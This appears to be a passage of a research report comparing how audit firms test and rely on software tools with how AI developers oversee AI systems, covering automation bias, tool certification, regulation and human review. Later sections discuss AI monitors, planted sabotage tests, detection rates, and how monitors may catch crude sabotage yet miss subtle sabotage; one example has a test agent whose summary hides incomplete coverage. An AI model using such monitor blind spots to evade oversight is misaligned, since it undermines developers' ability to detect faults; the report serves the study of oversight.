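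The auditors did not openly distrust the AI. Both groups agreed about equally that their firm considered the source credible. They also thought better of the bank's evidence when it rested on market data, whether their own evidence came from the AI or a human specialist. But this led to smaller corrections only when their own evidence came from the AI. The AI label seems to have mattered when auditors weighed the two sets of evidence against each other. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) suggests that auditors use the label as a mental shortcut, particularly when they aren't thinking hard.

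The evidence that aversion occurs is stronger than the evidence that it depends on the client's method. The researchers excluded 29 people who misremembered the source of the evidence or the bank's method. With them included, the interaction between the two factors is no longer significant (p = 0.16). Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, so auditors who use such systems every day may respond differently.

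### Reviewers who take effort for quality

People who review finished audits can also discount work done by software, even though the results create no extra work for them. Journal of Accountancy's *Perceptions about analytics-aided audit quality* (2020) is an interview with Emett, Kaplan, Mauldin and Pickerd, who ran two experiments on this. Experienced audit partners and managers acted as outside reviewers. Half evaluated an audit that used analytics, and half a traditional one. The two approaches provided the same assurance, but the reviewers rated the analytics-based audit lower.

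The researchers attribute the gap to visible effort. Reviewers thought the audit team had worked less hard when it used analytics, and they treated hard work as a sign of quality. They did not consider the effort the firm had put into building the tools.

The second experiment tested this explanation. Before the review, each participant read one of two speeches, neither of which mentioned analytics. One praised effort. The other argued that a good audit depends on how well the team carries it out, and that some laborious procedures add little. Reviewers who read the first speech again rated the analytics-based audit lower, while those who read the second rated the two audits about the same. The second group still thought that analytics took less effort, but did not rate the audit lower for it. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the second speech changed only how closely reviewers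 linked effort to quality.

The interview gives the direction of the gap but not its size. The participants had worked as peer reviewers or as quality reviewers within firms, so government inspectors may judge differently. Still, the result supports the auditors who kept a traditional test alongside the new one because they did not know what an inspector would accept. Emett similarly says that, for now, firms can't use analytics just to deliver the same quality at a lower cost, because reviewers may see the saving as a defect.

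### Phone numbers and bigger samples

The third mistake, excess checking, can start with a tool's input data. *Client data files and auditor skepticism* describes two experiments with a list of unpaid customer invoices. Some versions contained five small errors, such as typing mistakes, blank cells and a total that did not match the balance sheet. Some also had columns the auditor didn't need, such as customers' phone numbers.

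In the first experiment, a camera tracked the eyes of 37 auditing students. The students fixed their gaze on the list more often when it contained errors, which the researchers treat as a sign that the list was hard to process. The extra columns added to this difficulty only when the list also contained errors.

The second experiment showed the same lists to 97 professionals online, without eye tracking. The researchers told the professionals that last year's auditors had tested ten invoices, and then asked them to choose a new number. They chose larger samples when the list had both errors and irrelevant columns. The irrelevant columns did not significantly change how likely they thought a misstatement was. They planned more work without seeing more risk, as we would expect if they were checking too much.

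The evidence is suggestive at best. A total that doesn't match the balance sheet is a good reason to test more, so only the response to the extra columns looks irrational. The standard test for an interaction between errors and columns was not significant among the professionals, although the averages fit the pattern the researchers had predicted. The researchers planted no misstatement in the invoices, so the study can't show that the larger samples would have found nothing. Participants also couldn't send the file back, which many auditors would do first.

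Still, the professionals estimated that they spent 32% of their time cleaning up messy client files, time they could not spend investigating flags.

### Whether convenience explains the pattern

These findings seem to conflict, since auditors overrate a weak calculation, underrate an AI specialist and enlarge a sample because of some phone numbers. One possible explanation is that people accept output that lets them finish their work and discount output that causes more work or trouble.

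The interest-income experiment supports this directly. The test was the same for everyone, but auditors rated it differently depending on the result, and most said they preferred the result that saved them work.

The loan-loss experiment only partly supports the convenience explanation. The bank did not want a correction, so evidence for one was unwelcome whether it came from a person or a machine. Convenience alone can't explain why auditors gave the machine's evidence less weight. Perhaps auditors who want to avoid an argument with the client need a respectable reason to discount the evidence, and doubts about a machine give them one as long as the client's own method looks sound. That would fit the pattern in the table, but the experiment did not measure auditors' motives.

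Convenience doesn't explain the other two results well, because the outside reviewers had no work of their own to save and the professionals with messy files chose to do more. A broader explanation that covers all four cases is that people judge evidence by features that are easy to see, such as a clean result, a human author, long hours or a tidy file, and pay too little attention to whether the procedure would have caught an error. But this explanation is vaguer, because it doesn't predict which feature people will rely on when two point in opposite directions.

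One experiment could settle much of this by giving auditors either a clean result or a warning, from either a person or an AI. Commerford and colleagues tested only warnings. If auditors accepted clean results equally from both sources but discounted the AI's warnings, convenience would be a good explanation. If they also discounted the AI's clean results, algorithm aversion alone would be enough to explain the pattern.

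### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Experiments on AI oversight have an advantage over these audit studies because researchers can use questions with known answers. For *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers in the UK to judge an AI system's answers to 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first stated how confident they were in each option, then saw an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The researchers told them that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. Participants then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and stated their confidence again. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

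GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. The participants' final answers were correct on 74% without the list and 73% with it. After roughly 1,700 hours of research in total, they were no more accurate than if they had copied every GPT-4 answer. They must have rejected about as many right answers as they corrected wrong ones.

Their confidence in GPT-4's answers also rose after the research, even when the answers were wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But many participants treated a failure to find a contradiction as confirmation. One wrongly concluded that the AI was correct after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

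It is reasonable to be somewhat more confident after a search finds nothing wrong, but how much more depends on whether the search could have found the mistake. The auditors neglected this question when their weak test found no problems. In this case, the search often could not have found the mistake. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the points on its list would lead a nonexpert toward the right answer.

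The freelancers made two of the three mistakes. They relied too much on the AI, and they spent hours on checks that did not make them more accurate. A company therefore can't assume that more human review will correct too much trust.

Recchia and colleagues also reexamined the experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did better than both the assistant alone and people working without it. On the general-knowledge questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and they did best when they sent none. One would expect the opposite if cross-examining the assistant had produced the gains.

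The researchers suggest the simpler strategy of answering the questions you know and copying the AI on the rest. Someone who knows 40 of 100 answers and guesses the others from four options would score about 55 alone. An AI that gets 70% right on every kind of question would score 70. If the person answers the 40 and copies the AI on the other 60, they score 82 together. The pair outscores either one alone, even though nobody has caught the AI in a bad argument. The benefit disappears once the AI also knows the 40 answers the person knows.

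The transcripts don't prove that participants did this. They may have sent more messages on harder questions, which they would have got wrong more often in any case. The pattern also didn't appear in the other half of the original experiment, where people answered questions about long stories they had no time to read. They couldn't have known many of those answers in advance, so the gains there need another explanation.

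Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested simple methods on nonexperts, and that the bias may be weaker among experts or in a debate with several rounds. Their results show that a method for supervising AI should count as oversight only if it beats plain copying.

### Students who audited a shopping assistant

Unlike auditors, who usually prefer a clean result, testers who look for faults in an AI system want to find them. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 students at a US university tried to make an AI shopping assistant fail, for instance by giving unsafe advice or inventing product details. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with three AI agents. One suggested prompts, one detected possible failures in the conversation, and one drafted the report.

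With this help, the average share of prompts that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. The students decided what counted as a success while they could see the detector's output, so they may have written better prompts, judged the answers more harshly, or both. The number of different strategies each student tried also rose, from 2.5 to 3.3, and that figure doesn't depend on how they judged the answers.

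The students mostly kept what the agents gave them. The detector flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students recorded the same category of failure as the detector for 96% of those. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student admitted spending little time "actually thinking about it" when working with the AI.

They did not accept everything. They counted only 51 of the 310 exchanges as successful attacks, so at least 224 of the exchanges the detector flagged were not among them. They seem to have kept the detector's label even where they did not accept that the attack had worked. Without an independent judgment of the conversations, nobody can say whether 51 was too many or too few.

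The unedited reports fit the idea that people accept convenient output, since editing would have used up some of the 12 minutes, but automation bias would produce the same result. The two explanations lead to different expectations for an AI company. If people simply trust machines, a team looking for faults and a team waiting to release a product should both accept what the overseer reports. If convenience matters, the first team will be too quick to accept alarms and the second too quick to accept a lack of alarms. A company could check this by showing both teams the same transcripts, including some known failures.

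### Listing a test's weaknesses beforehand

The easiest remedy with experimental support is to have auditors list a test's weaknesses before they run it. In a second experiment in the interest-income study, Glover and colleagues asked some auditors to list one or more. All the auditors then got a clean result, and those who had listed weaknesses rated the evidence at 3.3, compared with 4.1 for the others.

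The same request had no effect on graduate students, who gave 2.8 with it and 2.9 without it. The researchers conclude that the prompt reminds people of what they know but can't supply knowledge they lack. GPT-4's list of points to research may have failed to help the freelancers for a similar reason, although many of the points were also poor.

Staff at an AI company could do something similar by writing down, before an overseer runs, which failures it would probably miss and what they could conclude from a clean result. They would need to do this beforehand because weaknesses are easier to overlook after a welcome result. Nobody appears to have tested this approach on AI oversight.

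*(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) proposes that AI agents that write and run software tests should make their reasoning open to inspection. The paper lists twelve things that an engineer may accept too easily, including the goal the agent chose, the result it expected, and its assurance that another agent did its share. In one example, an agent updates its tests after a change to a control system and delegates some of the checks to a second agent. The second agent reports no failures, but it has covered only some of the relevant cases, and the summary doesn't make this clear.

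Enoiu suggests that each test should come with an argument connecting its goal, claim and evidence, so that an engineer can see what is missing. This is a conceptual proposal without data. Enoiu lists the risk that engineers accept a coherent argument without challenging it, which could easily happen, judging by the 150 unedited reports. People may also approve an AI-written argument without reading it. Enoiu recommends measuring how often engineers open the evidence, challenge the output and accept false claims. How often they accept false claims comes closest to measuring overreliance.

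### Keeping the ability to check

These remedies depend on people being able to find mistakes when they look for them, and heavy use of AI may erode that ability. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with developers who were learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, and did not make them significantly faster on average. Because the developers were still learning, the experiments don't show that experts lose skills they already have. But experts may get less practice too. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who says that he now "barely look[s] at raw code".

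In a proposed comprehension audit, independent auditors test whether people at an AI company understand the work they are responsible for. The auditors choose and study a finished piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method. They then call in the people responsible, at short notice, for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The team has to explain how the work was designed, how it behaves and why they made their main decisions. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions. They don't have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field generally understands.

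The team passes, passes with conditions or fails. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the gap. Individuals face no penalty, but a unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make people more careful, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

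A company could run such audits on a random sample of its work. If teams failed to understand a quarter of the work, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they failed to understand 5% of it, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance.

The time people visibly spend on review would be easier to measure, but the outside reviewers' mistake shows the danger of relying on it. Bodkin and colleagues examined open-source AI projects at 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human review comments per line fell to 36% of its earlier level for code with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other code. Over roughly the same period, the typical regular contributor almost tripled the amount of code they submitted. Reviewers writing as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code would produce about the same fall. Each line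 gets less attention, but one can't tell from the figures whether reviewers understand the code less well or have learned to concentrate on the parts that matter. The researchers treat such numbers only as a reason to look closer.

A comprehension audit tests understanding directly, so a team gets no credit for hours spent. No AI company has piloted one, and the grading rules are still rough. The audit also doesn't fully measure the ability to catch errors, because a team may explain its work fluently and still have missed a flaw in it. The auditors in the interest-income experiment, for example, understood the weakness of their test but overlooked it when the result was clean.

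## Whether the tools work: tests before use and results afterwards

An audit team sees a tool's results only for its own client, so it can't tell how often the tool fails elsewhere. Audit firms therefore test their tools centrally, in a process called certification. Certification should establish that a tool gives reliable output and suits the audits teams will use it on. Firms can also check later whether a tool improved their audits, but they have put much more work into certification.

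### How the six largest UK firms certify a tool

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) describes how BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC certify their tools. The regulator requested information in April 2024 and met the firms that summer. It read their policies and followed a small sample of tools through certification. It was studying how the firms check their tools, so it didn't report how accurate the tools are.

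At all six firms, managers must approve a formal business case before anyone builds or buys a new tool. Firms prefer to take a tool from their international network. If the network has nothing suitable, most would rather build one than buy one, because a tool they build fits their systems and they control its design. When they buy, they look into the vendor's controls and data security.

All six firms then test whether the tool works as intended, for instance by comparing its output with the expected output or by reading its code. The specialists in charge of the firm's audit methods are also involved, and at most firms they have to approve the tool. Firms often try a tool on a few audits before releasing it widely, and some choose lower-risk clients for these trials.

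Such tests can establish that a tool does what its designers intended, but not that the design catches misstatements. A tool designed to flag every payment above $50,000 passes if it flags them all, even if every fraudulent payment in the ledger is for $49,000. To learn the tool's detection rate, a firm would have to run it on data with known errors.

The firms differed in what else they did:

| Practice | Firms (of six) |
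|---|---|
| Assessing the supporting IT controls in the certification template | 3 |
| Recording the tool's limitations in the certification template | 2 |
| Certifying tools from the global network again in the UK | 2 |
| Asking tool owners to confirm each year that nothing significant has changed | 2 |
| Recertifying every tool at least once every three years | 1 |
| Reporting usage against targets | 1 |
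| Formally measuring the effect on audit quality | 0 |

The four firms that did not record tools' limitations in the certification template told the FRC that training and guidance cover those limitations where relevant. But firms usually prepare formal training only for tools they expect many teams to use. Requiring an entry in the template would also make someone think about where a tool fails before the firm releases it. Auditors judged a weak test more cautiously when they had to list its weaknesses first, and listing a tool's limitations in the template could have a similar effect.

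Audit teams write some routines themselves, in languages such as Python and SQL, and these bypass the central process. Some firms also exempt tools that only a few teams use. In both cases, the team has to check the tool and complete a form. Some of the forms were worded so vaguely that filling them in seemed optional, and not every firm had finished setting up a process for such tools.

Some firms also had older tools that predated formal certification and had never gone through it. The firms said they had tested these tools when they introduced them, though the evidence might be less formal. Years of use give some reassurance, but only about faults that users would have noticed. A tool that leaves out some transactions can go undetected for a decade.

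Some firms had also begun to use machine learning to pick out unusual journals or revenue transactions. They acknowledged that their existing process might not cover the added risks. An AI tool raises questions about which model version it uses, what data its developers trained it on, and whether auditors can understand its output. In 2024 the firms were still planning changes to deal with this. The FRC urged them to make the changes as soon as possible, because audit teams were already using the tools.

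### Updating and retiring tools

Most firms recertify a tool only when someone changes it. They generally rely on the tool's owner to notice when a change is large enough to matter, and only some define such changes in their policies. The annual confirmation at two firms makes the owner consider whether there has been such a change. The three-year limit at one firm deals with a different problem, which is that an unchanged tool can become unsuitable if the firm's audit methods change.

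Firms generally don't check whether teams use only approved, current versions of tools. They rely on blocking unauthorized downloads and removing outdated software from staff computers. Only some firms have a written policy for retiring tools. The FRC expected few retirements at the time but thought they might become more frequent as firms adopt newer technology.

### What firms track after release

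Firms mostly monitored their more widely used tools, mainly to count how many teams used them, typically for licensing. None formally measured the tools' effect on audit quality. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025) quotes Emily Jefferis, KPMG UK's head of audit quality, who called the effect "a subjective matter" but said the firm carefully monitors the adoption of all its tools.

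She has a point, because audits differ in many ways and nobody knows how many misstatements remain after one. But a firm could still use narrower measures, such as counting how many of the misstatements its teams confirmed had first appeared on a tool's list, or comparing inspection results for audits with and without the tool. The FRC's *Audit Thematic Reviews*, a list of its past reviews, begins its entry for the 2020 review of technology with the question "Does the use of technology improve audit quality?" When the regulator asked the firms for information four years later, they had no formal measurements that could answer it.

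The firms' practices may have changed since 2024, and the FRC's recommendations have become more specific. According to a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), the FRC's March 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI recommends testing whether a tool consistently produces suitable output, then monitoring it for unexpected behavior and effects on audit quality. *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (FRC, 2026) presents the guidance as good practice and says it is not a response to identified quality deficiencies.

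The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that some firms now use generative AI to perform audit procedures, although inspectors saw little of it on the audits they examined. It calls for certification and monitoring to keep up with this use, and announces a review of how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI in audits. *FRC issues guidance on audit quality management systems* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the regulator also published a paper in December 2026 on designing monitoring procedures, with examples of evidence that a firm's quality measures are working. The planned review could show whether firms have started to collect such evidence for their AI tools.

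Overall inspection results don't show whether the tools work. In the 2025/26 cycle, the FRC inspected 116 audits and found that 79% needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before. Over the same period, it saw AI-based transaction scoring and automated matching of evidence become increasingly common. The tools may have had no effect, or other changes may have hidden their effect. Inspectors also look at different audits each year. A firm that recorded which tools each inspected team had relied on could begin to separate these explanations.

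### AI specialists and restatements

Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate the effect from outside the firms. For *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, they analyzed more than 310,000 résumés of people at the 36 largest US audit firms. They counted someone as an AI worker if their job, patents, publications or awards involved terms such as "machine learning". By this measure, AI workers rose from 0.08% of staff in 2010 to 0.37% in 2019.

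The researchers then looked at how often the firms' clients later restated their accounts. A restatement corrects financial statements that a company has already published, so it suggests that the auditor missed something. The main analysis covers 20,010 annual audits from 2010 to 2017 and adjusts for industry, year and many characteristics of the client, including size, growth and debt.

The table shows what happened when a firm's AI share had grown by one standard deviation more than average over the previous three years. One standard deviation is only about 0.07% of the workforce, or seven people in a firm of 10,000.

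| Type of restatement | Average rate | Associated change |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 14% | −5.0 percentage points |
| Material | 3% | −1.4 points |
| Related to revenue or accruals | 4% | −1.9 points |
| Involving the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 1% | −0.3 points |

The paper describes the first result as a 5.0% reduction in the likelihood of a restatement. But the coefficient of −0.050 comes from a linear model of a yes-or-no outcome, so it apparently means a drop of five percentage points, from 14% to about 9%. Seven extra AI specialists per 10,000 staff would then be associated with a drop of more than a third in restatements. Fedyk and colleagues argue that AI workers can have a disproportionate influence because they work in central teams whose tools the whole firm uses. This is plausible, but such a large effect also suggests that some other factor linked to AI hiring may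 explain part of it.

Several checks make some alternative explanations less likely. The association was stronger in 2014–2017 than in 2010–2013, as expected if the tools were improving and spreading. It held among both smaller firms (2.3 percentage points) and the four largest (5.6 points). Hiring people with general software or data-analysis skills did not account for it, and neither did the clients' own AI hiring.

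The same increase in AI staff also predicted a 0.9% drop in audit fees over the following year and a 2.1% drop over three years. It predicted 3.6% fewer accounting employees after three years and 7.1% fewer after four, with the reduction concentrated among junior staff.

### What fewer restatements can mean

A company restates its accounts only if they contain an error and someone later finds it:

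restatements = accounts with an error × share of those errors that someone discovers

Suppose 100 of 1,000 published accounts contain an error, and people later discover 40% of those errors. That produces 40 restatements. If better audits reduce the number of faulty accounts to 70, there will be 28 restatements. But there will also be 28 if the audits don't improve and people discover only 28% of the 100 errors.

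A good tool can even increase the number of restatements. If it reduces the faulty accounts to 70 but also helps auditors discover 60% of past errors, restatements rise from 40 to 42. *Client AI Adoption and Auditing*, a working paper on US public companies from 2010 to 2022, found that companies that adopted AI for their products became more likely to restate their accounts, but not more likely to have material misstatements. It interprets this as a sign of better detection. Either a fall or a rise in restatements may reflect better audits, depending on the setting. But someone who credits AI in both cases could never discover from restatements that it made audits worse.

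Serious errors are probably less likely to go undiscovered, so the fall in material restatements is better evidence than the fall in all restatements. SEC cases also fell, but that result is only weakly significant. Fedyk and colleagues found no significant link between AI hiring and two other measures of audit quality. One was unusual accruals, the accounting estimates that managers can use to shift profits between years. The other was mistakes in going-concern opinions, in which auditors warn that a company may not survive.

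Audit firms that hire AI specialists may also differ in other ways, such as having more money for training or dropping their riskiest clients at the same time. The main analysis adjusts for the clients' characteristics and for whether the auditor is one of the four largest firms, but not for other lasting differences between audit firms.

The result is also probably less certain than it looks. The 20,010 audits come from only 36 audit firms, and all of a firm's clients in a given year share the same figure for AI hiring. The statistical tests in the main analysis account for repeated observations of the same client, but not for the possibility that clients of the same auditor may have similar outcomes.

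### The same question at local offices

Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, used more than 407,000 résumés from 648 offices of 163 US audit firms between 2011 and 2019. They compared the change in each office after it hired an AI employee with the change in offices that had none. This removes lasting differences between offices, such as one always having better staff.

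An office might still hire an AI specialist just as its audits are improving for other reasons. The researchers therefore also used the local supply of AI talent to predict which offices would hire. An office in a city with many AI specialists can recruit one more easily, whether or not its audits are improving. The results held, although this method could mislead if those cities also attract better auditors.

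Offices with AI employees gave more accurate opinions on going concern and on clients' internal controls. Their clients were also less likely to have restatements that were material or involved the SEC. The going-concern result is much less ambiguous than the restatement results because a company's failure becomes known whether or not anyone searches its old accounts for errors.

The two studies disagree about staff and fees. Law and Shen found 4.3% more auditor jobs at offices that had hired AI employees, mainly at junior and middle levels, and no evidence of lower costs. When they tried to reproduce the earlier staffing result, it seemed to depend on controlling for two closely related variables, firm size and membership of the four largest firms. They also note that slower job growth is not a loss of jobs.

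The two studies also differ on where to measure AI use. Fedyk and colleagues found much weaker results for local hiring and concluded that the central teams matter most. The partners Law and Shen interviewed agreed that firms develop AI centrally, but said that local offices mainly decide whether to use it. Neither study measured whether a team used an AI tool on a particular audit.

There is moderate evidence that AI investment was associated with better audits, but much weaker evidence on how much better they were or on savings. Most of the data predate generative AI, so we can learn little from them about the tools firms are introducing now.

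### Counting use before catches

The audit record suggests that organizations will measure how much they use an AI overseer before they measure what it catches. The field evidence comes mainly from the six UK firms, but US interviews are consistent with it. Partners at the largest US firms told Fedyk and colleagues that they were expected to use AI tools on at least two or three clients, and that performance reviews took AI use into account. Such a target encourages people to use a tool whether or not it works well.

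Usage is easier to measure than what a tool catches, because software logs usage automatically, while measuring catches requires someone to know what the tool missed. The same is true for developers of AI overseers, so the expectation may carry over to them by analogy.

The figures on Anthropic's monitors fit this prediction so far, since they include counts of flagged and reviewed transcripts but no detection rate. However, this is one company, and it may have measured more than it published. A fair test would compare many developers' safety reports and note, for each overseer, whether the report gives a detection rate or only a count of what the overseer examined.

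### Faults planted on purpose

AI developers have an advantage over auditors, who seldom know what a tool missed in a real ledger. A developer can train a model to misbehave in a known way, or instruct an agent to insert a flaw into some code, and then see whether the overseer finds it. The sabotage test discussed by Bodkin and colleagues works this way. The developer also has to include harmless work, because an overseer that flagged everything would find every fault.

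The number of faults in the test limits what the developer can conclude. If an overseer catches all 59 faults in a test, the developer can be about 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of faults like those, because an overseer with a lower detection rate would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 59. Catching all the faults in a test of 29 supports a detection rate of only at least 90% at the same confidence.

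A widely used tool can still have a low detection rate. The probe for information leaks checked every call, but at its stricter threshold it caught only 21% of the calls that leaked.

But planted faults may not resemble natural ones. An AI overseer could score well mainly by catching the most obvious kind, as three of Gronewald and colleagues' detectors did. Suppose it catches 95% of crude sabotage and 20% of subtle sabotage. It would catch 80% of planted cases if 80% of those were crude, but only 35% of real cases if 80% of those were subtle.

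Planted faults will probably often be easier to catch than natural ones. Someone has to imagine a fault before planting it, and the people who built the overseer probably imagined similar faults. Natural faults can also be ambiguous, as when an agent reads an instruction a little too generously, whereas testers need cases with a clear right answer. But skilled testers trying to beat the overseer might invent faults that are harder to catch than any it meets in practice.

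A developer can reduce the problem by asking people who did not build the overseer to design the faults, and by reporting the detection rate for each kind of fault. It can also replay logs from real incidents, although these include only incidents that somebody noticed. Even then, missing many easy faults is a clear warning, but a high score is reassuring only about the kinds of fault in the test. The score is therefore more useful for comparing two overseers on the same faults than for estimating how many real problems one of them misses.

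### Measuring the person and the tool together

An overseer's detection rate doesn't account for the person who acts on its flags. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to determine how much human review an AI agent needs for the agent and its reviewers together to reach a required level of reliability. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. The lead researchers work at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI systems.

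They demonstrate it on a medical task. An agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives a verdict and says how confident it is. If its confidence is above a threshold, the organization accepts the verdict. Otherwise a clinician reviews the case. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

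R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. With Anthropic's Sonnet 5, for example, the organization accepts about 70% of cases, of which about 84% are correct. If clinicians get 90% of the others right, overall reliability is about 86%.

The researchers tested 16 AI systems on 750 cases. They used half the cases to choose each system's threshold and the other half to test it. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76%. The table shows four of the results.

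| System | Correct without review | Cases sent to a clinician | Reliability with review | Lower estimate | Lowest h that still qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | none |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more human review because its confidence predicts its errors less well. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was essentially unrelated to how well a system's confidence predicted its errors. A company therefore can't work out how many reviewers it needs from an accuracy score.

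GLM-5.2 was among the most accurate systems but did not qualify. It sent so few cases to clinicians that even perfect reviewers could not have raised its lower estimate enough for it to qualify. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence levels, and it qualified only because a clinician would review every case.

The thresholds also needed a safety margin. Chatrath and colleagues chose each one so that results on the first half of the cases exceeded the target by five percentage points. Across a range of targets, 95% of the policies met their target on the second half, compared with 46% without the margin. An organization that tunes an overseer and reports its score on the same cases is likely to overestimate its performance in the same way.

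The experiment's weak point is that no clinicians reviewed the cases, and the researchers acknowledge that their 90% accuracy rate is an assumption. If reviewers got 80% right, three of the 15 qualifying systems would fail with the same thresholds. At 75%, ten would fail. The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers ended up no more accurate than GPT-4. Clinicians have the expertise those freelancers lacked, but they would get the cases on which the agent was least sure, which are probably harder than average.

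The target is also modest, since a system with 76% reliability gets almost one case in four wrong. At a target of 85%, every system would have to send more than 90% of its cases to people.

The same equation can describe an AI overseer if its suspicion score decides which cases a person reads. Here h depends on whether reviewers follow up a real problem and recognize it, the two steps at which auditors often miss errors that a tool has flagged. A developer could measure h by planting faults in the reviewers' ordinary queue. The result would cover the whole process, including the reviewers, so the developer would not have to guess how well they perform.

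### Recertifying a tool that keeps changing

An audit firm can reasonably plan to recheck a stable tool every three years, but an AI overseer is unlikely to stay the same for that long. The READY experiment alone includes OpenAI models numbered 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6. If a company replaced the model behind its overseer every four months, it would use nine models in three years, and a fixed three-year limit would matter far less than whether each replacement triggered a new test.

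Chatrath and colleagues set out rules for what an organization must redo after a change. If it changes only its reliability target or its estimate of the reviewers' success, it can recalculate from existing results. If it changes how it scores the agent's work, it can rescore the old runs, provided the records contain enough information. After a material change to the agent, its tools or the kind of cases it handles, it has to run the tests again. These rules are stricter than the practice at most of the UK firms, which relied on a tool's owner to notice an important change.

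Ledgers look much the same from year to year, but an AI developer regularly replaces the model that the overseer watches. The new model may misbehave in ways the old one did not, so an overseer can become less effective even if it has not changed. The developer should therefore retest the overseer, with new kinds of planted fault, whenever it replaces the supervised model, as well as recertifying the overseer when the overseer itself changes.

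Software can easily repeat most of these tests, but the ones that involve people take more work. At Sonnet 5's threshold, 111 of the 375 test cases would go to clinicians, who would have to review a similar number for every new version. Measuring the reviewers' success rate once and reusing it, as companies will be tempted to do, is risky even if the new model is better. A model that handles more of the easy cases correctly leaves people with harder ones, so their success rate may fall.

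## What regulators require of evidence that a tool produces

A tool that passes every test at the audit firm's head office can still produce bad evidence on a particular audit. The audit team may give it altered data, claim that its output proves more than it does, or leave the exceptions it flags unexplained. The US regulator rewrote some of its rules in 2024 to deal with these problems, and the UK regulator has issued guidance on AI in particular.

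### The 2024 US amendments

The PCAOB's standards on evidence date from 2010, and in 2017 it began to study whether they still suited the software auditors were using. It found that some auditors used analytics in ways that might not produce enough evidence, while others avoided analytics because they were unsure what the rules allowed. The Board proposed changes in June 2023 and adopted them a year later as *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024).

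The amendments apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, according to the PCAOB's page on them. For most companies, the first accounts affected are those for 2026, which auditors will sign in early 2027, so it is too early to know whether the new rules improve audits.

Regulators don't require auditors to use analytics, and their rules don't address AI specifically. The six largest US audit firms reported an average of 18 analytic tools each in 2023, up from 13 in 2018. Fewer than 7% of the tools used AI, blockchain or software robots.

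### Data that has passed through the client

All of those tools used the client's data, and only about a fifth also used data from third parties. The client's data can be unreliable even when it consists of documents that outsiders wrote. A customer's purchase order is good evidence of a sale because the customer has no reason to invent it, but the auditor often gets purchase orders as a file from the client's system, where an employee could have changed them. If a company records a fictitious $3 million sale and adds a fake order to the file, the tool will match the two and flag nothing.

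The old standards required auditors to check information that the company produced, but had no specific rule for outside information that the company received and passed on. Paragraph .10A of the evidence standard, AS 1105, now requires the auditor to find out where that information came from and what the company did to it. The auditor must then test either whether the company changed the information or the company's controls over it. For example, an auditor could compare the orders in the file with the ones customers originally sent. The data are still reliable if the company only changed the date format from European to American, but may not be if it changed the amounts.

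The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents the auditors of US public companies, supported the aim but not the draft as written. In its comment letter, CAQ (2023) objected that the draft seemed to require auditors who chose to test controls to test the general controls over the company's computer systems in every case, whatever the risk. It also wanted auditors to be able to check the information directly. The Board largely agreed, and the final text allows direct checks and requires tests of computer controls only where they are applicable.

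Auditors still found the paragraph unclear. In July 2025, the CAQ argued in its *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date* (2025) that one possible reading would impose significant costs without a matching benefit. The PCAOB kept the effective date but softened its enforcement. Under its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), an auditor may skip the separate test after concluding that there is "no more than a remote possibility" that changes have made the information unreliable. The auditor must base that conclusion on the risk of misstatement, the importance of the evidence, and the results of other work. The PCAOB (2025) later issued staff guidance with examples.

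This saves pointless work on low-risk data, but it also lets auditors decide that tampering is unlikely without testing for it. A well-made false purchase order looks like a real one until someone compares it with the customer's copy. An auditor who skips the comparison relies heavily on their own understanding of how the company handles the data.

### One test, several purposes

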